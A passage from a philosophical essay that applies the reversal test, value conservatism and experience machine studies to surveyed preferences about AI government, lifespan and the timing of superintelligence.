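Much depends on whether anyone tells Ruth how her preference may have formed. She might laugh and admit that she would love to have the machine. Or she might say that she had no way to appeal against the housing office and would have even less against an AI. The second answer gives an independent reason for her preference, and if that reason now sustains it, Colburn no longer has grounds to call the influence covert. Bruckner would have accepted the preference even before that conversation, provided that she was going to endorse it. Surveys don't include the conversation, so Colburn and Bruckner would disagree about the answer the pollster recorded.

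Omar's preference looks the least likely to be adaptive, but Elster warns that we may suspect adaptation whenever the best thing a person can have is also the best thing she can imagine. Omar has lived only under human government and likes it best. In his favour, he hasn't disparaged the alternative, as people usually do in cases of sour grapes. He grants that AI would manage the budget better but still prefers self-rule.

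Lena's case is different because she may have had no preference to examine. Decision theorists often assume that people's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, doubt that this is true even of someone choosing a film from a streaming service, and they count forming a new preference as a kind of preference change. Lena may have formed hers only after the pollster asked. Neither Elster nor Bovens offers much reason to object to her answer, yet of the three answers it is probably the weakest guide to what the person giving it would want after a week's thought. This supports Dorsey's view, because adaptation didn't cause whatever is wrong with her answer.

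## Applying the reversal test

We can apply the reversal test without knowing how a preference formed, so we can use it even on Lena, who had never considered government by AI before the pollster called. If she thinks it would be bad for machines to make more public decisions than they do now, we ask whether it would be good for them to make fewer. If she thinks that would also be bad, her answers imply that the present share is better than any share near it, and we ask her why.

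Bostrom and Ord devised the test for continuous parameters, things that vary by degrees, such as lifespan or a tax rate. A value of such a parameter is a local optimum if a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few values are local optima, just as few spots on a hilly road are summits. It would therefore be a coincidence if the present value were one, and anyone who thinks it is should have a reason. If she can't give one, Bostrom and Ord think we may suspect status quo bias.

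Let V(*x*) be how good things are when the parameter has the value *x*. A small change *d* alters V by roughly V′(*x*) × *d*, where V′(*x*) is the slope at *x*. Unless the slope is zero, slightly raising and slightly lowering *x* have opposite effects, so they can't both make things worse.

### Four defences of the present level of intelligence

Bostrom and Ord apply the test to a safe, affordable genetic technique for making people more intelligent. Critics of such techniques have predicted boredom, fiercer competition, deadlier weapons and wider inequality. Some add that if everybody became more intelligent, nobody would gain an advantage. Yet hardly any of them would welcome a technique that made everybody slightly less intelligent, although the same reasoning implies that it would make weapons less deadly and people more contented. Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend the present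 level of intelligence, and think that all four fail here but can succeed in other cases.

One argument for keeping a trait at its current value is that evolution has already found the best one. This works well for the size of the heart relative to the body, since natural selection would have weeded out worse ratios, but it works badly for intelligence. Large brains used to be riskier because food was scarce and big-headed babies were dangerous to deliver, and both problems have shrunk. Abstract reasoning is also more useful in an office than on the savanna. Evolution also favours having descendants, which is different from having a good life.

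Another defence appeals to transition costs. An American can think the metric system superior and still oppose switching to it. Bostrom and Ord accept this reasoning about height, because making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would mean altering clothes, vehicles and buildings. But they argue that if people became more intelligent, schools would have to rewrite their curricula once, while the benefits would be permanent.

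The third defence is that a change would probably help a little but could do enormous harm. Bostrom and Ord reply that surprises can also be good, so uncertainty favours the present only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or science. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, is less sure the tribe should have said yes. Its members would probably have lived longer, but he sees no good reason to think they would have been happier.

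Finally, some philosophers hold the person-affecting view that we should benefit only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, we have no reason to create cleverer people just because they would have better lives, and a drastic enhancement might replace an existing person instead of benefiting her. Bostrom and Ord answer that practically nobody would eat lead paint to become a little less intelligent, which suggests that a little more intelligence would be good for the person who gets it. As for drastic change, children turn into very different people as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them.

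### The poisoned water

The double reversal test is meant to deal with all four defences at once. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical has entered the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If nobody intervenes, people will recover from the brain damage but keep the effects of the therapy, so they will become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Bostrom and Ord ask whether they should pour more poison into the water to prevent this.

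Almost everyone would say no. They would therefore accept the same condition that enhancement would have produced without the poison. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for enhancement is strong in our own world, where the water is clean. "The status quo" can mean the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if we leave things alone. The two normally coincide, but in this story they differ. People switch from the first meaning to the second when the poison clears, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the present level matters.

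Bostrom and Ord believe that the refusal to poison the water already takes account of transition costs and risk, but that seems hasty. By the time the chemical disappears, society has paid for the therapy and watched it work for years. Someone deciding whether to introduce the therapy from scratch still has to pay for it and doesn't know that it will work. Going back also has transition costs, and poisoning a reservoir is a nasty way to do it. It would be fairer to ask whether people would go back if doing so were free and harmless, and then to count the cost and risk of introducing the therapy separately.

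### Would you shorten life to 60?

Lifespan is a good parameter for the reversal test, provided that people who reject a longer life are not just rejecting a longer illness. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 Americans whether they would like to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. With only mental or only physical youth guaranteed, 65% of answers were for 85. With both guaranteed, 80% of people chose 120 or more, including 42% who chose to live indefinitely. So most people who seem to oppose a longer life would accept one if they stayed young in both mind and body.

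Suppose one of the remaining opponents expects to live to 80 and turns down 150 healthy years. We ask whether she would shorten healthy life to 60. The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to asking itself this question in its report *Beyond Therapy*. The council worried that a life with no end in sight might lose some of its worth, and wondered whether we had already gone too far and should undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. It said it would not favour doing so, but denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council stopped there, without explaining why both longer and shorter lifespans would be worse.

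The question about 60 is vivid, but a double refusal proves less than it seems to. Imagine someone whose ideal is a life of 100 years, and who minds a miss equally in either direction. She prefers 80 to 60, and she also prefers 80 to 150, because 80 is only 20 years from her ideal and 150 is 50 years from it. She has no attachment to the present lifespan. In general, a person like this will refuse both offers whenever her ideal lies between the two midpoints, so the size of the steps matters a great deal:

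| Offers in place of 80 years | Ideal lifespans that would lead someone to refuse both |
|---|---|
| 60 or 150 | Anything from 70 to 115 |
| 70 or 90 | Anything from 75 to 85 |
| 79 or 81 | Anything from 79½ to 80½ |

It is therefore better to start with a change of an extra year or two. A person who rejects both 79 and 81 years is claiming that the best length for a human life is almost exactly 80 years.

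She might support it by pointing to overpopulation, the example in the Alignment Forum's entry *reversal test*. But shorter lives would ease crowding, so she would also need to explain why she doesn't want them. A hard limit would explain this, such as a water supply that can support the present population but no more people. A general feeling that the world is too full would instead be a reason to shorten life.

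Or she might say that a life needs an end to give it shape. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* defends this view, arguing that a natural limit gives acts of love more meaning. On the question "Why 100?", it concedes that much of its case would apply equally to a limit of 200 or 300 years. Its remaining reasons for choosing 100 include the fear that the old would keep the young out of good jobs, and the thought that nobody would want to do two centuries of manual labour. Those reasons are sensible in a world of paid work, but they would lose most of their force if nobody needed a job after AGI.

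Some people would accept the shorter life. *To Live or Die* reports that 21% of 715 students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia wanted to live fewer than 80 years. According to *How Long Would You Like to Live?*, 1,500 Japanese people surveyed in 2018 wanted to live to 77 on average, when life expectancy was 81 for men and 87 for women. People who want a shorter life than they can expect pass the reversal test, because they would welcome a change in one direction. But in the Japanese survey, people who wanted shorter lives were more likely to worry about money, illness and loneliness in old age. They may have adapted to a poor set of options, which the reversal test cannot detect.

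We shouldn't count someone as passing the reversal test just because she would trade years for something else. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 64% said they would accept a shorter life if it kept them free of physical and mental decline. That trade changes both lifespan and health, so someone could accept it and still want as many healthy years as possible.

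When people compare whole worlds, they can also judge the best lifespan to be far from the present one. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a survey of 198 Britons in which 69% preferred a world of 2 million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. The preference for fewer, longer lives began to weaken only at around 150 years, and at 200 it had fallen to 52%, which is indistinguishable from a tie in a sample this small. If status quo bias had dominated these answers, we'd expect the turning point to be much nearer to 80.

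The double reversal test is easy to apply to lifespan. Suppose that pollution is about to take ten years off healthy life, and that a drug to slow ageing would restore them. Later the air clears, and people who took the drug can expect to live longer than they did before the pollution. Bostrom and Ord ask whether they should then take up heavy smoking to bring their lifespan back down. Someone who would take the drug and wouldn't take up smoking has to explain what would be wrong with taking the drug if the air had always been clean. She could reasonably say that it costs too much, or that it's dangerous and she would only risk it in an emergency. She could not say that people aren't supposed to live to 90, because she accepted living that long when she declined to smoke.

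### A few more decisions for the machines, or a few fewer

Suppose machines make 10% of a county's public decisions, mostly on parking permits and simple benefit claims, without an official looking at them first. If Lena doesn't want the share to rise to 12%, does she want it to fall to 8%?

Omar, the former councillor who believes that people should govern themselves, may well say yes. He would give the benefit claims back to officials, so he passes the test. Bostrom and Ord allow that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass too. Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he wants parents to be open to whatever child they get, and he seems to think that parents already control too much. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, argue that many supposed objections to enhancement are really arguments for enhancement in a different direction. Similarly, the complaint that nobody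 can argue with a machine is a reason both to change how the county handles the permits it has already automated and not to automate more.

If Lena opposes 8% too, she could say that the 10% are cases where the rules give one clear answer, and that the next 2% would need judgment, such as deciding which family gets a council flat. That would meet the challenge, because it explains why a smaller or larger share would be worse than the present one. By the same reasoning, she should be happy to automate any clear-cut cases that remain, and she ought to have a view about what should happen if machines turn out to have good judgment.

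Lena would have a weaker case if she argued that the county has found the right share by trial and error, which is the nearest equivalent to the argument from evolution. Trial and error needs time and steady conditions, and neither the machines nor their share of the work has stayed the same for long. If offices keep buying software, the share will rise unless somebody stops it. Lena would then have to choose between keeping the share at 10% and leaving things alone.

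For a double reversal, imagine that an epidemic leaves a third of the county's officials too ill to work for three years. To keep housing applications from piling up, the county lets machines decide them, and families wait no longer than before. Most people would probably accept this. Then the officials recover. Would Lena give the housing decisions back to them, or leave the machines in charge and find the officials other work?

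If she would leave the machines in charge, she has accepted the arrangement she rejected before the epidemic, with healthy officials available and machines deciding who gets a flat. That is some reason to think that the county should have introduced it anyway. But the reason may be weak, depending on why she would leave things as they are:

- The machines' record over three years may have reassured her. In that case her original caution was reasonable, and the lesson is to run a trial.
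- The officials may have forgotten how to do the work, or found other jobs. Then she is stuck with the machines, and being stuck with them is an argument against having started.
- She may simply have got used to them, in which case her new preference is as open to suspicion as her old one.

We can rule these out by telling her that the record contained no surprises, that the officials have kept their skills, and that handing the work back would take no money or effort. If she would still keep the machines, she has no obvious reason to refuse them in a normal year.

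She might still return the work to officials, because she thinks families are entitled to a decision from somebody voters can remove and that only an emergency justified suspending this. Many people take the same view of emergency powers. Her answer is coherent, and the double reversal provides no argument against it. It also helps her that someone has to decide who does the work, so returning it to officials can look as much like the default as leaving it with machines, whereas in the poisoned water case intelligence would have risen by itself once the poison cleared.

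### Large changes, bundles and points of no return

The county moved from 10% to 12%, but most surveys about AI futures ask about something closer to 100%. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord admit that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. This is the problem with offering people 60 years or 150. Someone who rejects both a world run by machines and a world without computers has told us only that she'd like something in between.

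Small steps are more informative, but they can add up. *Weak transhumanism* discusses how a series of moderate enhancements can compound into a radical one. In the county, forty steps of two percentage points each would take the share from 10% to 90%. A voter who compared each step only with the one before might approve all forty and be appalled by the result. Her approval of the first step is therefore weak evidence about the fortieth, which needs to be judged separately.

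Post-AGI arrangements also differ from the present in many ways at once. A respondent may be comparing her own life with a world that has no jobs, much longer lives and an AI in charge of the budget, and that combination has no opposite we could offer her. We can test one element at a time, but the elements interact. People might welcome more machine decisions if they had a good right of appeal but be alarmed if they had none, so the best share of decisions for machines to make depends on what else changes. We may therefore be unable to judge the whole arrangement by combining the answers to separate tests.

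Other choices have no intermediate values. A country either lets an AI hold public office or does not, so if it currently does not, there is no change in the opposite direction to consider. For a choice like this, it makes more sense to swap the status quo by asking people to imagine that they already have AI ministers and to say whether they would remove them. Researchers have done this with an imaginary machine that simulates a happy life.

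Thresholds are a more serious limit, because they can make a preference for the present entirely rational. They give the argument from risk its strongest form. Suppose each further step brings a gain *g*, but has a probability *p* of taking humanity past the point where it could undo its decisions, causing a loss of *L*. The expected value of the step is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. If the loss is 200 times as large as the gain, any probability above about half a percent makes the step a bad bet. A step backwards carries no such risk, but it makes the county's offices slower. Someone who believes this can oppose both directions without bias.

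She does need a reason to think the danger begins near the current level. If she has no idea where the point of no return is, the same reasoning would have led her to stop at 5%, and would lead her to stop again at 15%. Her reason could be something specific about the next step, for example that it would put machines in charge of the systems people would use to switch those machines off. The double reversal doesn't help with a threshold, because it depends on our being able to undo the first intervention later, and we may not be able to if there is a point of no return.

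### Disputes about the burden of proof

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, thinks the reversal test puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Normally, people who want the public to worry about something have to produce evidence for it, as climate scientists did. Bostrom and Ord instead ask people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future to show that they are not biased. Nordmann compares this with creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution and, when biologists can't supply it, want creationism treated as an equal. *Limits to human enhancement* similarly objects that anyone who claims to improve something should show that the result is better.

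Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing enhancement. He denies that a human being is a collection of parameters that we can optimise one by one.

The charge of a false choice is unfair, since Bostrom and Ord describe several ways to reject both options and reject extra height themselves. Clarke finds the creationism comparison unconvincing as well. Creationists ignore overwhelming evidence for evolution, but Bostrom and Ord have no similar body of evidence against enhancement to ignore. One of Nordmann's examples has also dated. He cites human-level AI by 2050 as an incredible future that distracts us from the present, but few people would now call it incredible.

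His point about separate parameters is much better, and it applies more strongly to whole societies than to intelligence. The dispute over the burden of proof seems partly to confuse two questions. A company that wants to hand housing decisions to a machine should show that the machine is fair and safe. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* associates the precautionary principle with reversing the usual burden of proof, and the principle may require a great deal from the company. Lena, however, isn't proposing anything. We are only asking whether her opinions are consistent, and although it is fair to ask for her reasons, the company must still give its own.

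Clarke accepts the burden but argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test and clarify what the burden is. He also thinks that they missed one way of meeting it and overestimated how often the test is useful. Their wording treats a person's failure to explain herself as grounds for suspecting bias, but plenty of people have good reasons that they can't put into words for a pollster. Such a person might fear either that a change will succeed and have bad side effects or that the attempt will go wrong, and Clarke separates these two fears. Asking Lena which of them worries her would be fairer than drawing conclusions from her silence. She may also just value what already exists, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen did. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, doubt that this supports a sweeping objection to enhancement, but it is at least a reason,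 and Nebel also takes it seriously.

If Lena passes, we have one less reason to discount her answer. She could still be misinformed, resigned like some of the Japanese respondents, or have a bad reason for stopping at 10%. If she fails, and small steps really were available, we have some evidence that she likes the present share because it is the present share. If she changes her mind when she hears the question, Bostrom and Ord take that as a sign that bias affected her first answer, though she may only have been thinking about it for the first time.

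Failing the reversal test also doesn't show whether Lena should prefer a higher or a lower share. The local-optimum argument implies that some nearby share is probably better than 10%, but it could be 8% as easily as 12%. Lena could make her views consistent by deciding that machines already do too much.

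## Checking for good reasons to prefer the present

When Lena says that the county's present mix of human and machine decisions is better than slightly more or slightly less automation, under the reversal test she has to explain why. She may have no cost, risk or threshold to point to. She could still answer that the arrangement is good, that it already exists, and that people should hold on to good things they have. Bostrom and Ord would take this as a sign of bias, but some philosophers think it can be a good reason.

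### Why subjective theories can't condemn the bias

On an objective theory of rational preference, the outcomes themselves give us reasons to prefer one to another. The way pain feels, for example, is a reason to avoid it. On a subjective theory, no preference is irrational just because of what it is for, and we have reason to want something only insofar as wanting it serves our other preferences. Subjective theories are important in economics, and economists also tend to call status quo bias irrational. Nebel argues that these two positions conflict.

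Subjectivists criticise preferences that are uninformed or arbitrary. Better information would remove some status quo bias, but experimenters also find it in people who seem to have all the relevant facts. A subjectivist could add that an ideally rational person would choose without knowing which option was the status quo. That would remove the bias, but only by assuming that it doesn't matter which option is the status quo, which is the point in dispute.

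A subjectivist might object that favouring what exists now is as arbitrary as the preference of a man Derek Parfit imagined, who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would rather have hours of agony next Tuesday than five minutes of slight pain on another day. Nebel considers two meanings of "arbitrary". If it means that the preference relies on an unnatural category, then "what exists now" is no less natural than "what happens to me", and few people think self-interest is irrational for that reason. If it means that nothing about the outcomes counts in favour of the preference, the subjectivist is relying on the objective theory.

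A third possibility is that the status quo had an arbitrary origin. Nebel imagines a genie offering to move British traffic to the right overnight, without accidents or expense. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left, and a subjectivist might explain this by saying the left was chosen arbitrarily long ago. But keeping the left would be no more rational today if left-handed people had originally chosen it out of superstition.

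Lena may still be wrong, but someone who thinks preferences are all we have to go on can't discount her preference merely because it favours the status quo. They would need a view about what is worth preferring, and she could then argue that existing things are worth preferring.

### Cohen's case for keeping things

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends conservatism about value, a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a sculptor can make a slightly better statue only by destroying a fine one. In Cohen's view, someone who happily agrees to this treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty, when the statue itself deserved care. Nebel compares this with the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. However good the later children are, they don't make up for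 the loss of the earlier ones.

If Cohen is right, Lena can oppose change in both directions without making a mistake, since either change might break up something worth keeping. Nebel thinks this only partly defends her preference, because her reason may be weaker than the reasons for change. Cohen's view also gives no reason to keep anything bad. Ancient Egypt had both pyramids and slavery, and Nebel thinks that in most such cases ending the injustice matters more than preserving the rest. He warns that people can use conservatism to rationalise preferences they hold for worse reasons.

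### This council or some council

To see which present practices Cohen's argument could protect, we need to distinguish valuing a particular thing from wanting there to be things of its kind. Suppose Omar thinks people should govern themselves, and would want to introduce self-government in a country that lacked it. He doesn't need conservatism to defend that view. Cohen defends a different attitude, which Omar would also have if he were fond of his own town council and sorry to see a slightly better one replace it.

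A useful check is to ask whether someone would accept an equally good replacement. A person who would gladly swap her choir, language or circle of friends for an equally good one values that kind of thing rather than her particular one. Most people would refuse. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) describes a case in which you pick up a stranger's $10 bill just as one of yours blows over to the stranger. Neither of you has lost anything worth regretting, because money is only a means. Much of present life is more like the $10 bill than the choir. Hardly anyone would miss tax returns if the state could raise money without them. Paid work is harder to judge, because one job may be only a source of income and another a craft that somebody loves.

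People can also reasonably want to conserve kinds of things. Nebel thinks it would be regrettable if humans lost the capacity for sexual pleasure, even if they gained enough intellectual pleasure to make up for it. Someone might similarly regret the end of novels by human authors, even if AI wrote better ones. But better AI novels wouldn't stop anyone from writing, although human authors might lose readers. Human rule is more vulnerable, because an AI and an elected council can't both have the final say over the same budget. Conservatism is most relevant where the new arrangement would replace the old one rather than exist alongside it.

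### Erin becomes a painter

Some preferences for what one has may deserve less weight even if nothing is wrong with what the person prefers. Dorsey argued this in 2010, some years before he called adaptive preferences a red herring. In his example, Erin spends years trying to become a great dancer. After many rejections she takes up painting, and she changes her preferences to match to spare herself further frustration. She now prefers the life of a great painter to that of a great dancer.

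Painting isn't a worse life than dancing, but Dorsey denies that Erin's new preference makes it the better life for her. In his terms, the preference lacks authority over her wellbeing. He bases this on a principle he calls Independence, which holds that whether one outcome would be better for someone than another does not depend on which is more likely to happen. Erin's preference does depend on likelihood, because she came to prefer painting as the life she could expect to have.

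Independence would count against many answers about AI futures, because people base their hopes on the working lives and lifespans they expect. It would also count against the views of anyone who has come to favor AI because they think it is inevitable.

Nebel objects that Independence would rule out some obviously good reasons to prefer the present. For example, Americans may be better off without the metric system only because switching to it would be expensive. So what is better can depend on what already exists. Dorsey could respond by applying Independence only to life after the switch, ignoring the cost of switching. Nebel accepts that a narrower version might avoid the objection but doubts it would still condemn status quo bias.

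His other objection, from alienation, is harder to avoid. Nebel asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. To live the first life, he would need far more athletic ambition and much less love of philosophy, so he would care about very different things. Independence requires him to compare the lives without giving special weight to what he cares about now. Nebel sees no reason why a judgment about what is better *for him* should be so detached from his actual attitudes.

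He thinks Erin's preference may or may not have authority. If she learned that she could succeed as a dancer after all, she would have some reason to keep painting, since she would otherwise lose her idea of herself as a painter, but that reason might be very weak. The fact that her change of heart spared her misery doesn't add to the preference's authority. It may be good for a short child to stop longing for a basketball career, but that doesn't make the alternative a better life.

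The alienation objection gives our survey respondent a reason to prefer the present. A post-AGI arrangement might make her happy partly by turning her into someone who no longer minds the things she minds now. How far she should defer to that later self is a separate problem.

### People in a post-AGI world could say the same

Suppose a country hands its budget and courts to an AI. Sixty years later, people have built careers, customs and friendships around the arrangement, and a reformer shows that human government would now work slightly better. On Cohen's view, these people have a reason to refuse the change, and Omar has the same reason to refuse AI government today. The two refusals are consistent, just as two parents can each have reason to save their own child first. But we can't use conservatism to judge which of the two worlds is better, and Omar can't use it to argue that his great-grandchildren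 should change their government back.

The symmetry also creates a problem much sooner than sixty years. Nebel imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college Cohen loved, becomes a Christian rock label and a venue for children's birthday parties, and that someone could reverse the change the next day. As long as the new All Souls has some value of its own, Cohen's principle supports keeping it and gives no reason to restore the old one. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, reports that Cohen accepted this implication but considered it a shortcoming.

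Quigley also doubts that valuing particular things commits us to keeping them, since a painter can care about individual paintings and still destroy one to make another. He bases conservatism on attachment instead. We become attached to things by spending time with them, and it hurts to lose them. Being content with some of what we have also makes for a happier life than constantly looking for improvements. Since attachment fades gradually, the fellows of All Souls would have good reason to restore their college the next day but perhaps very little after fifty years.

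This seems a better account of what most people feel, but it gives a weaker reason to prefer the present. Losing human government would be painful for people who had lived under it, but much less so for children who had never known it. That is a reason to make changes slowly, but not to rule them out forever. On Quigley's account, people can even have reason to favour things that don't exist yet, such as a house they have spent years designing. An enthusiast who has spent years planning for life after AGI could claim the same kind of attachment.

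*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) offers another explanation, that many of the things in Cohen's examples are valuable partly because of their history. A replacement lacks that history, so it may not be more valuable. This would be a reason to prefer today's councils to new AI ones, at least until the new ones had a history too.

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* rejects the view altogether. It argues that people have a known bias towards the status quo, so we would expect them to find conservatism attractive even if it were false. That is a good reason for caution, but the attraction is more selective than a general bias would be, since we feel it strongly about children and hardly at all about $10 bills. Still, the students who refused to part with their mugs weren't protecting anything precious, so bias probably explains some of the attraction.

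The post also asks how long the badness of a replacement lasts. If it is a single loss of, say, 1,000 units, parents should swap their child for one who would be 1,500 units happier. The results are also strange if the loss continues for as long as the original would have existed. Suppose a barely happy immortal dies after a century and a slightly happier person takes her place, and this happens again every hundred years. On this view, each replacement makes things worse, so the final world, where people are extremely happy, is worse than one where the immortal lived on.

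Readers of the post replied that a sensible conservative opposes replacement only when the gains are small, and that the immortal would have had far more total happiness than any of her successors. The first reply works for statues and councils but less well for children, whom most parents wouldn't exchange for any gain. However, love for one's own child can explain that refusal without a general principle about existing things.

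### Is the present a safe baseline?

No individual can really keep the present, because everyone alive now is ageing. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues that people who compare AI development to Russian roulette forget this. He thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

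Let *x* be the probability of failure. Launching gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The arithmetic is correct, but the result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Launching comes out ahead if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years if it succeeds | 97% |
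| 60 years if it succeeds | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good as a year now | 67% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, with humanity's survival worth another 1,400 | 49% |
| 1,400 years, with humanity's survival worth another 14,000 | 9% |

The first four rows follow from Bostrom's formulas. Discounting matters so much because, at 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years now, while 40 expected years are worth about 18. Even without discounting, people may not value years in proportion to their number. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, although the expected number of years is the same.

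The last two rows include a factor his model leaves out. Suppose a person values the survival of humanity as much as *S* extra years of her own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. Launching is then better for her only if (1 − *x*)(1,400 + *S*) is greater than 40 + *S*. The more she cares about what happens after her death, the less risk she should accept. Conservatism about value gives her reasons both for and against launching. Existing people are the clearest example of valuable things that replacements don't make up for, which is a reason to want them to live longer. But a failed launch would also destroy every language, council and choir she wanted to keep.

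### Objections to the model and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objects to counting only people alive today, and to considering only their wellbeing when they also care about other things. He suspects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1%. His guess fits leogao's polls, in which most people wanted immortality and most also thought building superintelligence was a bad idea. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

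Bostrom says in the paper that he is leaving future generations for later work and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He does consider concern for others, and suggests that wanting more time for one's grandchildren might roughly cancel out wanting an early launch for one's parents. This doesn't address concern for people not yet born. In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom added that he doesn't consider the focus on existing people correct all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on current citizens than on the distant future, but a government can favour its current citizens without being indifferent to human extinction.

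Another critic pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people to give the remaining 3% just over 1,400 years each. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. Both points are fair, and they mean that a respondent can accept every number in the model and still oppose the launch.

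The choice between now and never is also artificial, because waiting may make the launch safer. In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom lets the risk fall each year while people keep dying at the usual rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, his formula puts the best launch date about nine years away, when the risk would still be 32%. In more elaborate versions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment for months or a few years, during which researchers could study the actual system.

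Delaying superintelligence would do much less harm if medicine could slow ageing without it. Bostrom agrees that this could justify a far longer delay, but critics complain that he never estimates how likely it is. The omission matters for interpreting surveys, because people who want much longer lives but oppose superintelligence may simply hope to live longer without it.

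## Comparing judgments from before and after a change

Omar and Lena have lived only under human government, so they have to imagine the alternative. We could swap the status quo by asking them to imagine that an AI already governs them, and see whether their answers change. Since nobody has lived under an AI government, we could also look at people who have been through some other large change, such as kidney failure or a lottery win, and compare how they feel with how outsiders expected them to feel.

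### Already in the machine

The best-known status quo swap uses the experience machine, a thought experiment Robert Nozick proposed in 1974. You float in a tank with electrodes on your brain and seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing that none of it is real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and many philosophers took that refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's version to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) chose reality.

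Those students believed they were already living in reality. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked other students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine by mistake and could now unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% wanted to leave when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still points to status quo bias, along with risk aversion.

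De Brigard gave each version to only 24 students, according to Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points. Chance would not easily explain the fall from 84% to 54%, but the two groups came from different universities and answered differently worded questions. The Monaco result is much less certain, because with samples this small, being a millionaire could have made reality a good deal more attractive without the figures showing it.

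A rival explanation is that people don't want to unplug because they would lose everyone they have ever known, which is hardly a bias. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, attributes this objection to the philosopher Basil Smith and describes a relevant experiment. Of 140 Americans offered a permanent place in a machine, 42% thought they should accept. Another 101 were told that their friends and family had all entered machines of their own and were permanently out of reach. In that group, 68% thought they should accept, even though both groups started out in reality.

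Relationships therefore explain much of what looks like attachment to reality. The result doesn't fully support Smith, though, because the machine offered only simulations of the missing people. Someone who loves her actual friends, in the way Cohen thought we should value particular things, doesn't get them back by plugging in, only the feeling of having them around. That feeling is also the closest thing left to her old life.

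Weijers's earlier study tried to remove the status quo altogether. About 80 students advised a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. Of these students, 55% chose the machine for him, compared with 16% who chose it in Nozick's version. Based on intermediate versions, removing distractions from Nozick's story accounted for 16 points of the roughly 40-point increase, choosing for a stranger for 12, and splitting Boris's past evenly for another 12. Only the last 12 points measure the starting point's effect alone. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their own lives, but it changes other things too.

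Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that a person could value reality and still want Boris to take the much happier life. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people (90%) chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the lack of an option to say the lives were equally good a serious mistake. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. The missing option matters more for interpreting the 90%, because someone who valued reality only slightly would have given the same answer as someone who valued it above everything else.

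| Version | Starting point | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | Reality | 79 | 84% |
| Real life not described | Machine | 24 | 54% |
| Real life in prison | Machine | 24 | 13% |
| Real life in Monaco | Machine | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, machine far more enjoyable | Half and half | About 80 | 45% |
| Boris, both lives equally happy | Half and half | 81 | 90% |
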